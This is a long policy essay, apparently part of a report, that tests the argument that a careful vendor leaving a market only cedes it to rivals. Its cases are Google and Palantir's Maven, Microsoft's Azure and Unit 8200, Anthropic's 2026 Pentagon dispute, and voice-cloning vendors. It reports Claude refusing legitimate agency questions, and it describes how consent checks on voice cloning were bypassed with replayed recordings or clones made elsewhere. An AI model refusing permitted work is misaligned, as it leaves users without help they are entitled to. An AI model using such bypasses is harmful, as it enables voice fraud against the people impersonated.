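*Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (Poulson, 2023) reported that in May 2023 the Pentagon published a notice justifying its purchase of Palantir's Maven software without competition. A year later the Army awarded Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists only one bid for it. Palantir received another award of about $100 million later in 2024, according to *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026).

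Maher (2025) reported in *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B* that the Pentagon added $795 million to the 2024 contract in May 2025 without extending it beyond May 2029. That raised the contract's ceiling, the most the government may spend, to $1.275 billion. The Army told DefenseScoop (2025) that it was anticipating future demand. HigherGov shows about $329 million committed so far.

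In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered the Maven Smart System to become a program of record, which gives it a formal place in the Pentagon's budget. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system. The Pentagon could do without Google in 2019 because it had several other suppliers. It would probably have much more trouble replacing Palantir, because officers across every military service now use the company's platform.

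### Whether the replacement was less careful

Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. CSIS also describes people checking the AI's labels. How useful a check is depends on how much time an officer spends on it, and one officer in Manson's book described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), from IHRB, an institute that studies business and human rights, finds no sign that Palantir has asked whether targeting systems properly distinguish combatants from civilians.

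Google never said how it would have run a targeting system, so its safeguards cannot be compared with another company's. Under its 2018 principles, it would presumably have refused the work. If it had stayed in Maven and kept to those principles, it would have faced the same decision again in 2020, with its software more deeply embedded in the project.

One member of the Maven team has accused Google of doing harm by leaving, but for a different reason. In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike killed ten Afghan civilians. Maven played no part in the strike, and the team member wrote on LinkedIn that the ten would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone cameras. This is one person's opinion about software with a weak early record, and Kraus thinks it is unclear whether automated warfare increases or reduces civilian deaths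 overall.

The accusation also conflicts with the ceding argument, because the complaint here is that rivals took over too slowly. If a product prevents harm, withdrawing it does more harm when rivals replace less of it. A company cannot use both objections about the same product over the same period.

Peter Asaro, vice chairman of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, welcomed Google's departure in 2018 because he thought it slowed a potential arms race in autonomous weapons, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* (2018). He and the Maven team member agree that Google's exit delayed the Pentagon, but disagree about whether that was good. Any delay was modest, since Maven was in use at more than 60 sites in 2018, the year of the protests.

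### Microsoft's case for staying

In October 2018, Microsoft replied to Google's withdrawal while bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud computing contract. Microsoft's Brad Smith wrote in *Technology and the US military* (2018) that leaving the military market would "reduce our opportunity to engage in the public debate" about using new technology responsibly. He said Microsoft would sell the armed forces its best technology and argue for laws on its use. Soon afterwards, he told Cheddar that the company would be more persuasive if it stayed engaged.

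Microsoft's leaders had privately concluded that Google, by dropping out of the bidding, was losing any real influence over how the weapons would be used, according to a press report reposted by Asymmetric Dialogue as *Microsoft, unlike Google, will sell Pentagon artificial intelligence, other advanced technology* (2018).

These claims concern two kinds of influence. The first is influence over public debate, which doesn't require a military contract. Microsoft, for example, kept campaigning for a facial recognition law after it had declined to sell the technology to police. The second is influence over how a particular army uses a particular product. A vendor can get that from a contract if it knows what the customer is doing and is willing to stop supplying it. Microsoft's experience in Israel later tested both conditions.

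### Google drops its pledge

In February 2025, Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, explained the new principles in Google's *Responsible AI*, writing that AI had become a general-purpose technology, countries were competing to lead in it, and democracies should lead. They also wrote that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together to support national security, among other aims. They did not mention the removed promise. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, said the removal could affect the type of work the company pursues, according to The Boston Globe's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*.

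Google's old principles listed weapons among the things it would not do. Under the new ones, Google asks whether each project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. It also considers whether the work needs custom research or relies on widely available technology, which resembles asking whether another company would do the work if Google declined. Google had listed a similar factor in 2018, but only for uses it had not ruled out.

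Manyika and Hassabis make a version of the ceding argument about countries instead of companies. The rivals they have in mind are evidently undemocratic governments, and the US cedes nothing to them when its army buys from Palantir instead of Google. Their reasons therefore don't depend on anything that went wrong in Maven after Google left, and would have applied just as well in 2018, except that competition between countries has since intensified.

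Google's absence did little to slow the program. In 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to help Ukraine find Russian targets, and on its busiest day it sent Ukraine 267 targets. CSIS reports that the United States used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran in 2026. The Pentagon also did not become more willing to accept a vendor's limits, as its dispute with Anthropic that year showed.

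The clearest effect was on Google itself, which kept a public rule against weapons work for almost seven years, until its leaders changed their minds. By 2026, Google had an agreement to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

### Intercepted calls on Microsoft's cloud

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The unit had collected millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank since 2022, according to Arab News' *Israel's Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025). The journalists relied on 11 sources, according to Globes' *Israel uses Microsoft Azure to spy on Palestinians*. The claims that officers used the recordings to plan air strikes and justify arrests depend on three unnamed sources from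 Unit 8200.

Microsoft had already reviewed its Israeli military business once, after complaints from employees and the public. In May 2025, it said it had found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or used its technology to harm people, but acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines (Microsoft, 2025). It opened a second review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it.

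On 25 September, fifty days after the newspaper reports, Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had searched only its own business records, such as accounts and emails, because it promises customers that it won't read their data. It never confirmed what was in the recordings or how officers used them.

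The ceding argument assumes that a careful company's safeguards work while it stays in the market, and this case counts against that assumption. Microsoft's terms prohibited the mass surveillance of civilians. If the reports are right, Unit 8200 stored the calls for about three years anyway, and during that time the terms protected nobody. Microsoft had promised its customer privacy, which kept it from checking. IHRB adds that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because the best-informed staff disclosed the least. Smith credited The Guardian, whose sources had information Microsoft could not get itself.

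Microsoft could act once it knew. It treated the ministry as an ordinary commercial customer under its standard terms, and it could suspend a service for a breach. Microsoft is not part of Nimbus, the Israeli government's cloud program, which Google and Amazon supply. Whether either company could do the same depends on what the Nimbus contract allows, and a government that fears losing its cloud services has good reason to bargain over the right to suspend them.

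### Where the recordings went

Unit 8200 moved the data out of the Netherlands soon after the first reports, before Microsoft had made its decision, according to The Guardian as relayed by the news agency JNS. JNS says the data was reportedly going to Amazon Web Services. Reporter.gr's *Η Microsoft διέκοψε την πρόσβαση του Ισραήλ σε υπηρεσίες cloud*, a Greek account of the same investigation, puts the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes and describes the move to Amazon as a plan. Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, also says only that the ministry "apparently planned" to use a competing cloud, and cites public reporting for this. None of these accounts confirms that the data reached Amazon.

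If they are broadly right, the unit replaced its storage within weeks, before Microsoft withdrew anything. Storage is easy to replace because one large cloud can hold recordings about as well as another. The AI services that Microsoft disabled may have been harder to replace. Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* reported in May 2026 that the episode was harming Israel's defence establishment more than people had first assumed.

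No public evidence shows whether Amazon would have supervised the data better or worse than Microsoft had. The data had been in the Netherlands, within reach of European privacy law, which worried Microsoft. The Greek account says the unit moved it outside the European Union, which may have weakened its legal protection. The newspaper reports, not Microsoft's decision, prompted that move, but any vendor's exit could have the same effect if the customer takes its business to a country with weaker law.

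### Effects beyond the contract

Microsoft changed its own management and review practices more than it changed its customer's choice of cloud. Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left in May 2026 after an investigation into the subsidiary's work with the ministry, and Microsoft put the subsidiary under its French management, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. In its final report, Microsoft promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, periodic checks as circumstances change, and closer attention to how it manages staff with foreign security clearances. It has also opened an anonymous channel for employees to report suspected misuse. The ministry still buys software, cloud services and AI, including translation, from Microsoft.

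Human Rights Watch (2025) and other human rights groups had asked Microsoft for a wider withdrawal in a letter published in October 2025. In May 2026 EFF, a digital rights organisation, joined another letter asking the company to release its findings and suspend all business tied to serious abuses. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, took the cut-off as a sign that large technology companies are increasingly able to limit state surveillance. They can do so when they find out about it, but a state with another cloud provider ready can respond by switching.

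A rule against certain uses, like the one in Microsoft's own terms, does little if nobody at the company can tell what the customer is doing. Microsoft's new reviews address this weakness, which the case exposed, more directly than Google's pledge would have. But Microsoft still cannot read the data, so it will depend on its employees to report misuse, and some of those in Israel had previously served in Unit 8200.

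## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the firms that replaced it

Microsoft learned from journalists what its Israeli customer was storing, then switched off a service under its standard terms. Anthropic, by contrast, tried to settle in advance what the US military could do with its models. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, expelled the company for refusing to drop two of its limits. Anthropic had wanted to stay, but its expulsion, like a voluntary exit, meant the Pentagon had to find other suppliers for work the company was already doing. Much is now public about who those suppliers were, when they arrived and on what terms.

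### How Anthropic came to serve the military

According to Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first AI company to deploy frontier models on the government's classified networks. Amodei (2026) gave the reason in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, writing that it was of "existential importance" that democracies use AI to protect themselves against autocratic rivals. Military and intelligence agencies used Claude to analyse intelligence, run simulations and plan operations. Amodei also said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

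The rivals in this argument are countries, as they are in Google's 2025 principles. The argument gives American companies a reason to supply the American military, but it doesn't establish what the terms should be or whether Anthropic in particular has to be a supplier.

Reason's *Anthropic Labeled a Supply Chain Risk, Banned from Federal Government Contracts* notes that Anthropic's published usage policy has prohibited domestic surveillance and the design of weapons since June 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a contract a year later despite these limits.

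That contract was one of four, worth up to $200 million each, that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced in July 2025 for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". They also agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, forecast the risks of coming models and take part in simulated crises. In return they could receive briefings on military operations and threats.

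These terms gave the companies the kind of access Microsoft's Brad Smith had in mind in 2018, when he argued that a vendor has more influence if it stays engaged. But Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that such close collaboration casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on military use.

### Two exceptions and one demand

The quarrel began when the Pentagon wanted to amend these contracts to extend the work on classified networks. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions.

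One was mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work but pointed out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could assemble those records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and a contract that permitted all lawful uses would allow this.

The other was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but he considered today's models too unreliable to control them. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, and said the Pentagon had not accepted.

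The Pentagon would deal only with companies that accepted "any lawful use". According to Common Dreams, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If he was right, exceptions for these two uses would not have stopped the military from doing anything it wanted to do. The remaining dispute was over whether a supplier may forbid the government from doing something that Congress has not forbidden.

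The Pentagon also had a practical argument about reliability, since officers who build a model into their plans need to know that it won't refuse halfway through an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed in court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. Anthropic later fixed the refusals, but its objection to the operation is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that the company had never objected to particular operations.

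The Pentagon thus sees a possible point of failure in what Anthropic regards as a safeguard. Both views can be accurate, because a model that sometimes refuses unlawful orders will probably sometimes refuse lawful ones too, and soldiers may be depending on it to carry those out.

The Pentagon also objected to more than Amodei's two exceptions. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, later said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic's general usage policy does prohibit designing weapons, but Amodei did not list this among the points in dispute.

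Before the talks failed, officials threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. They also threatened to force the company to remove the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Amodei noted that the first threat implied Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential. On 26 February he refused to remove the safeguards, while workers at Google asked their own company for similar limits.

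### The expulsion and the court rulings

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label typically applied to firms with ties to foreign adversaries, such as China's Huawei. He also said that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Hours later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a deal to supply its AI to the Pentagon's classified networks (AP, *What to know about the clash between the Pentagon and Anthropic*).

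Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic sued over both on 9 March. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems.

The two lawsuits ended differently. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

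On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority considered only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and found that it was. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The majority thought the law behind this designation did not require malice by Anthropic, but the dissenting judge thought it did. The majority also attributed the designation to a failed contract negotiation, whereas Lin had found retaliation.

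*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes how little the majority required to uphold the designation. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude once it was in use. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send it updates. By that standard, OpenAI could be a supply chain risk too, since it says it can update the filters on the models it supplies.

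On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse. Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the judges would probably rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. On the same day Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Unless the court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but under Lin's ruling it cannot bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

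### How long replacement took

OpenAI announced its agreement within hours, but moving the work took more than six months. IT-Online quoted Hegseth as saying that Anthropic would keep providing its services for "no more than six months", or until 27 August. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that the work on Palantir's Maven Smart System had moved months earlier.

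By 13 October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, was saying that the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael and Sankar both had reason to make the change sound easy, since Michael was defending his department's decision and Sankar's company sells the platform on which much of the switch took place.

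The switch was slow partly because Claude was already part of military platforms and rivals needed clearance for classified work. The war with Iran also began within days of the order. US Central Command used Claude in its bombing campaign, including to identify targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept.

A slow replacement can reduce harm if the customer has to do without the product in the meantime, but Anthropic kept supplying the Pentagon while its successors got ready. Amodei had promised to help with a smooth transition and to avoid disrupting military operations. That was responsible when the military was about to fight a war, but it kept the replacement rate close to one throughout. Anthropic's removal may have changed which models the military used, but it probably did little to reduce the military's overall use of them.

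The quality of the replacements is harder to establish. Michael said that officers who used Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. One unnamed official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed features missing from the government's unclassified platform, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison is little evidence of how the models themselves differ.

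The Pentagon may also have replaced some Anthropic products less completely than others. Asked whether it still used Claude, Michael answered, "Not for sort of war activities," which does not rule out other uses. In May he had called Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding and patching software flaws, a separate matter that the whole government was handling.

Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, regardless of any dispute with the supplier. That reliance should have given Anthropic more bargaining power than any later vendor will have, yet Anthropic could not keep its two exceptions. The Pentagon now buys from several companies, so if one refuses a demand, the Pentagon could replace it within days with another that is already on its networks.

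### Were the new terms weaker?

If the new suppliers are as careful as Anthropic, removing Anthropic did no direct harm. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims that its agreement has "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". Two of its three red lines match Anthropic's exceptions, and the third rules out high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scoring.

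The table sets the terms that Anthropic sought beside what is known of its rivals' terms.

| Company | Uses allowed | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Technical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | No mass surveillance | No fully autonomous weapons | Safeguards built into Claude |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional surveillance | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires a human | Cloud only, with OpenAI's own filters and staff |
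| Google | All lawful uses | Unknown | Unknown | Fewer restrictions than in its ordinary models |
| xAI | All lawful uses | Unknown | Unknown | Fewer restrictions than in its ordinary models |

OpenAI's red line rules out directing autonomous weapons altogether, but its contract rules this out only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore adds little if the Pentagon's own policy allows a particular weapon. Reason reports that Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, confirmed soon after Altman's announcement that the agreement rested on "all lawful use", which xAI had also accepted.

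OpenAI replies that its contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen it. In the published extract, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is dated January 2023, but the surveillance laws are listed without specifying which version applies.

OpenAI also supplies its models only through the cloud, and argues that this is a safeguard because a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. Cloud-only supply is an obstacle for a drone that has to work when its communications fail, but less of one for a weapon with a data link, which could in principle take instructions from a model in a data centre.

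OpenAI improved its surveillance terms within days. The original wording prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI published new terms that prohibit intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data, which covers the example Amodei had given. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) could not use its services without a new agreement. The parties had not yet signed the revision at that point, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

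Critics doubted the new language too. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept that the word "intentional" was worryingly unclear, since an agency could collect Americans' data during another task and say it hadn't meant to. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, said he did not believe the contract really excluded the NSA. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, an Intercept report from 2026, concludes that the agreement allows any use the government considers legal.

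The same report describes a contract document in which the Pentagon asked for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says the document was a draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the final contract doesn't contain it. The Pentagon also denies that the phrase appears in any active contract with OpenAI. Even if the document was a draft, it shows what the Pentagon wanted, which is consistent with the Pentagon's argument in court about reliability.

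OpenAI may monitor military use of its models better than Anthropic did. It says it runs its own filters, can check whether anyone crosses its red lines, and has engineers and safety researchers with security clearances involved in the work. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had both contract terms and safeguards inside its models, but Anthropic seems to have seen little of how the military used them. Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know whether Claude had played a part in an American air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. If OpenAI's monitoring works as described, it could notice a breach that Anthropic would have missed. Outsiders can't check whether it does, because the government blacked out the whole section on "System Oversight" in the contract papers it released.

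Less is known about Google and xAI. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports that both accepted "all lawful use" and removed some restrictions from their models, while OpenAI offered the Pentagon the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its standard guardrails. The Intercept found no oversight section in the papers it received on either company. But in September it was still waiting for their classified-network contracts, which may include one.

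OpenAI's terms are therefore probably close to Anthropic's, with looser wording and perhaps better monitoring, while Google's and xAI's are probably weaker. Anthropic already allowed its models to analyse intelligence and plan operations, which make up most of the work, so the gap in safeguards concerns only two uses that the Pentagon says it doesn't want. The change of supplier matters little unless a future defense secretary wants either one, in which case the difference between a flat prohibition and "all lawful purposes" could matter a great deal.

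### What acceptance would have achieved

Someone who believes the ceding argument might say that Anthropic should have accepted the Pentagon's terms, since a rival was going to anyway. But the Pentagon's price for staying was the removal of the safeguards that were supposed to make Anthropic's presence worthwhile. Suppose that, without them, Anthropic's models would have done the same harm per unit, $h$, as its rivals'. Refusal then changes total harm by

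$$q(rh - h) = qh(r - 1),$$

which is zero if rivals replace everything and negative if they replace less. On these assumptions refusing could not make things worse.

The assumption of equal harm may be too strong. Anthropic could have given up its two exceptions and kept other advantages, such as more reliable models or staff who were quicker to raise concerns. It would then have had to show that these advantages outweighed the loss of the limits. The ceding argument is a much better reason to stay with safeguards than to give them up in order to stay.

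### Why OpenAI signed

OpenAI gave two reasons for its agreement. It believes the military needs strong AI because potential adversaries are adopting the technology, and it wanted to calm relations between the government and the AI companies. It said it had stayed out of classified work earlier because its safeguards weren't ready. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, and asked officials to try to resolve the dispute with the company.

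OpenAI could have argued that a less careful company would otherwise have taken the work, but this is not one of the two reasons. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and AP reported that the Pentagon planned to put Grok on classified networks despite concerns about its safety and reliability. If OpenAI had also refused, xAI might have gained a larger share of the work.

But by signing, OpenAI also made it easier for the Pentagon to do without Anthropic. If OpenAI had waited even a few weeks, officials would have had to choose between accepting Anthropic's two exceptions and relying more heavily on xAI, just as a war was starting. Altman called the deal "definitely rushed".

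OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. Identical terms could have done more for safety than any single contract clause, because the Pentagon couldn't have played its suppliers off against one another. But this would have worked only if the Pentagon had also declined to buy on looser terms, and nothing made public so far shows that it did.

### The price of refusal

The contract Anthropic lost was worth at most $200 million, about 1.4 per cent of the company's annualized revenue of $14 billion in February 2026. By May, annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, according to Harris and Cho.

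The designation threatened much more of Anthropic's business than the contract. Some defence contractors stopped using Claude, and others waited to see what would happen. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though this is the company's own figure, not a court's assessment of damages. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that contractors may still have to identify where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report it, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to.

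Anthropic also gained from the dispute. On 28 February Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store, and some users reportedly deleted ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's agreement. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, its shares rose from an offer price of $83 to close at $97.17. The company's growth had other causes, above all demand from businesses, so these figures show that Anthropic could afford to refuse, not that refusing was profitable. A company that depended on military contracts would have had far more to lose.

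Anthropic's refusal probably improved the terms on which OpenAI, its main replacement, works with the Pentagon. OpenAI added its ban on surveillance through purchased data four days after Amodei publicly raised that problem, while OpenAI's own users were protesting. In the formula, this lowers $h_r$, the harm per unit from rivals. Anthropic could hardly have obtained this benefit by quietly accepting the Pentagon's wording. OpenAI has since said it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

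The D.C. Circuit has held that the Pentagon may exclude a supplier for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considers essential to national security. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the ruling stands, a smaller vendor that wants to keep a limit on military use will have to consider whether it could survive the same supply-risk designation.

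## Voice cloning and sexual images

The Pentagon needed months to replace Anthropic because few companies could supply its classified networks. Consumer AI tools are much easier to replace. Someone who wants to copy a voice or fake a nude photograph can choose among many services, some of them free, and a new seller needs little money to start. The argument that refusing to sell is futile should therefore be strongest in this market.

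### OpenAI holds back Voice Engine

Voice cloning software takes a recording of someone speaking and produces new speech in the same voice. In late 2022 OpenAI developed Voice Engine, a model that needs only text and a 15-second sample to do this. OpenAI used the model for ChatGPT's preset voices and in late 2023 began letting a few partners test cloning. In March 2024 it announced in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* that it would not release Voice Engine widely for the time being.

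OpenAI said its reason was the risk of misuse, especially in an election year. Two months earlier, thousands of New Hampshire residents had received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. OpenAI wanted banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, and the public to learn what the technology could do. It also thought any company releasing the technology broadly should check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and keep a list of prominent people whose voices the service would not copy.

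One of the partners, a hospital group in Rhode Island, used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour, working from a video she had recorded for a school project. Holding back the tool meant that patients elsewhere had to wait or use another company's product.

Voice Engine was still unreleased more than a year after OpenAI announced it, according to BGR. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to a cloning product called Custom Voices, but only for eligible customers. Customers must still apply through OpenAI's sales team and upload a recording in which the speaker reads a set sentence of consent. The voice in that recording must match the sample, and an organisation can make at most 20 voices. OpenAI has therefore moved from withholding voice cloning to offering it under conditions, with roughly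 the consent check it recommended in 2024.

### Who sold voice cloning in the meantime

OpenAI's restraint did not keep voice cloning off the market, because start-ups were already selling it, as Fortune (2024) noted at the time. One of them, ElevenLabs, made the tool used for the fake Biden call. Fraudsters were using cloned voices as early as 2019, when a manager at a British energy company wired more than $240,000 abroad on the instructions of a voice he took to be his boss's. Senator Maggie Hassan cites the case in letters published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of Congress.

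Two months after OpenAI's announcement, Huo's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (2024) reported that some of the most popular tools still let users impersonate political leaders. The best comparison of vendors is *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, published in March 2025 by the American non-profit Consumer Reports. Its researchers chose six free or cheap products with a range of safeguards and tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available audio, as a scammer might do with a video from social media.

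They easily cloned voices with four of the six services. Brookman told a Senate subcommittee (*Statement of Justin Brookman*, 2025) that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked users to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the right to clone the voice. The other two, Resemble AI and Descript, asked users to speak a phrase. NBC Miami reports how well those checks worked.

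| Product | Consent check | How it held up | Name or email enough for an account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | User's own statement | Nothing to get past | No |
| Speechify | User's own statement | Nothing to get past | Yes |
| PlayHT | User's own statement | Nothing to get past | Yes |
| Lovo | User's own statement | Nothing to get past | Yes |
| Resemble AI | Speech recorded live | Testers played a recording from a computer | No |
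| Descript | Spoken consent statement | Hard to fake without a clone from another service | Yes |

The exception for Descript matters most for the ceding argument. A scammer can clone the victim's voice at a service that doesn't check for consent, then use the clone to record and submit Descript's consent statement. A careful vendor's check is then only as strong as the weakest check elsewhere in the market. OpenAI's consent sentence could in principle be faked the same way, which may be one reason to keep screening customers as well.

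Pressure on the weaker vendors has grown since. In April 2026 Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and the video company VEED. She asked ElevenLabs, among other things, how many attempts to clone forbidden voices it had detected and how many had succeeded. Without such figures, outsiders can tell which safeguards a vendor has but not how well they work. In July the Consumer Federation of America (2026) complained to federal and state authorities that Speechify still had "virtually no meaningful safeguards", more than a year after the test. This is a campaign group's allegation, which the authorities would have to establish.

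xAI, which accepted the Pentagon's looser terms, now has a stricter check than those four vendors had in 2025. It compares the voice reading a passphrase with the voice in the sample, and The Decoder relays its claim that users therefore cannot clone anyone else. Nobody should take "cannot" literally after the test of Resemble AI, but the example does show that a company can be careful with one product and careless with another. The premise that rivals are less careful has to be tested product by product.

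### Would an earlier release have reduced fraud?

A supporter of the ceding argument could say that OpenAI should have released Voice Engine in 2024, with its consent check, to give customers an alternative to ElevenLabs and Speechify. Many honest customers might well have switched, but scammers would have had no reason to, since the other services were cheap and did not check for consent.

Suppose a careless service has 1,000 customers, of whom 100 are scammers. A careful competitor opens and attracts 500 of the honest ones. The careful company has a record free of misuse, and the share of scammers among the careless service's customers doubles from a tenth to a fifth, but there are still 100 scammers. Comparing harm per customer would show a large safeguard gap between the two companies, even though the careful one's arrival had protected nobody. The ceding argument depends on the careful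 vendor taking business from careless ones, but here it would take only customers who weren't causing the harm.

An early release could still have helped indirectly, by taking revenue from the careless services or by showing legislators that a consent check was practical. But OpenAI could publish the design of a check without selling anything. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* does something similar by describing a "voice consent gate", which unlocks cloning only when the speaker agrees.

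It is also uncertain whether OpenAI's refusal reduced fraud. ChatGPT had far more users than any of the start-ups, so a free voice-cloning feature might have tempted people who would never have looked for a specialist tool, though professional fraudsters would have found one anyway. The Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026) cites an FBI figure of $893 million for Americans' losses to AI-related scams in 2025. That figure covers every kind of AI, so it can't be used to estimate how much a cloning feature in ChatGPT would have added.

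### Services that undress people

Voice cloning has many good uses, and a consent check separates them fairly well from the bad ones. "Nudify" services, by contrast, take an ordinary photograph of a clothed person, nearly always a woman, and generate a fake nude. The big image-model providers generally refuse such requests, so a separate trade has grown up to fulfill them.

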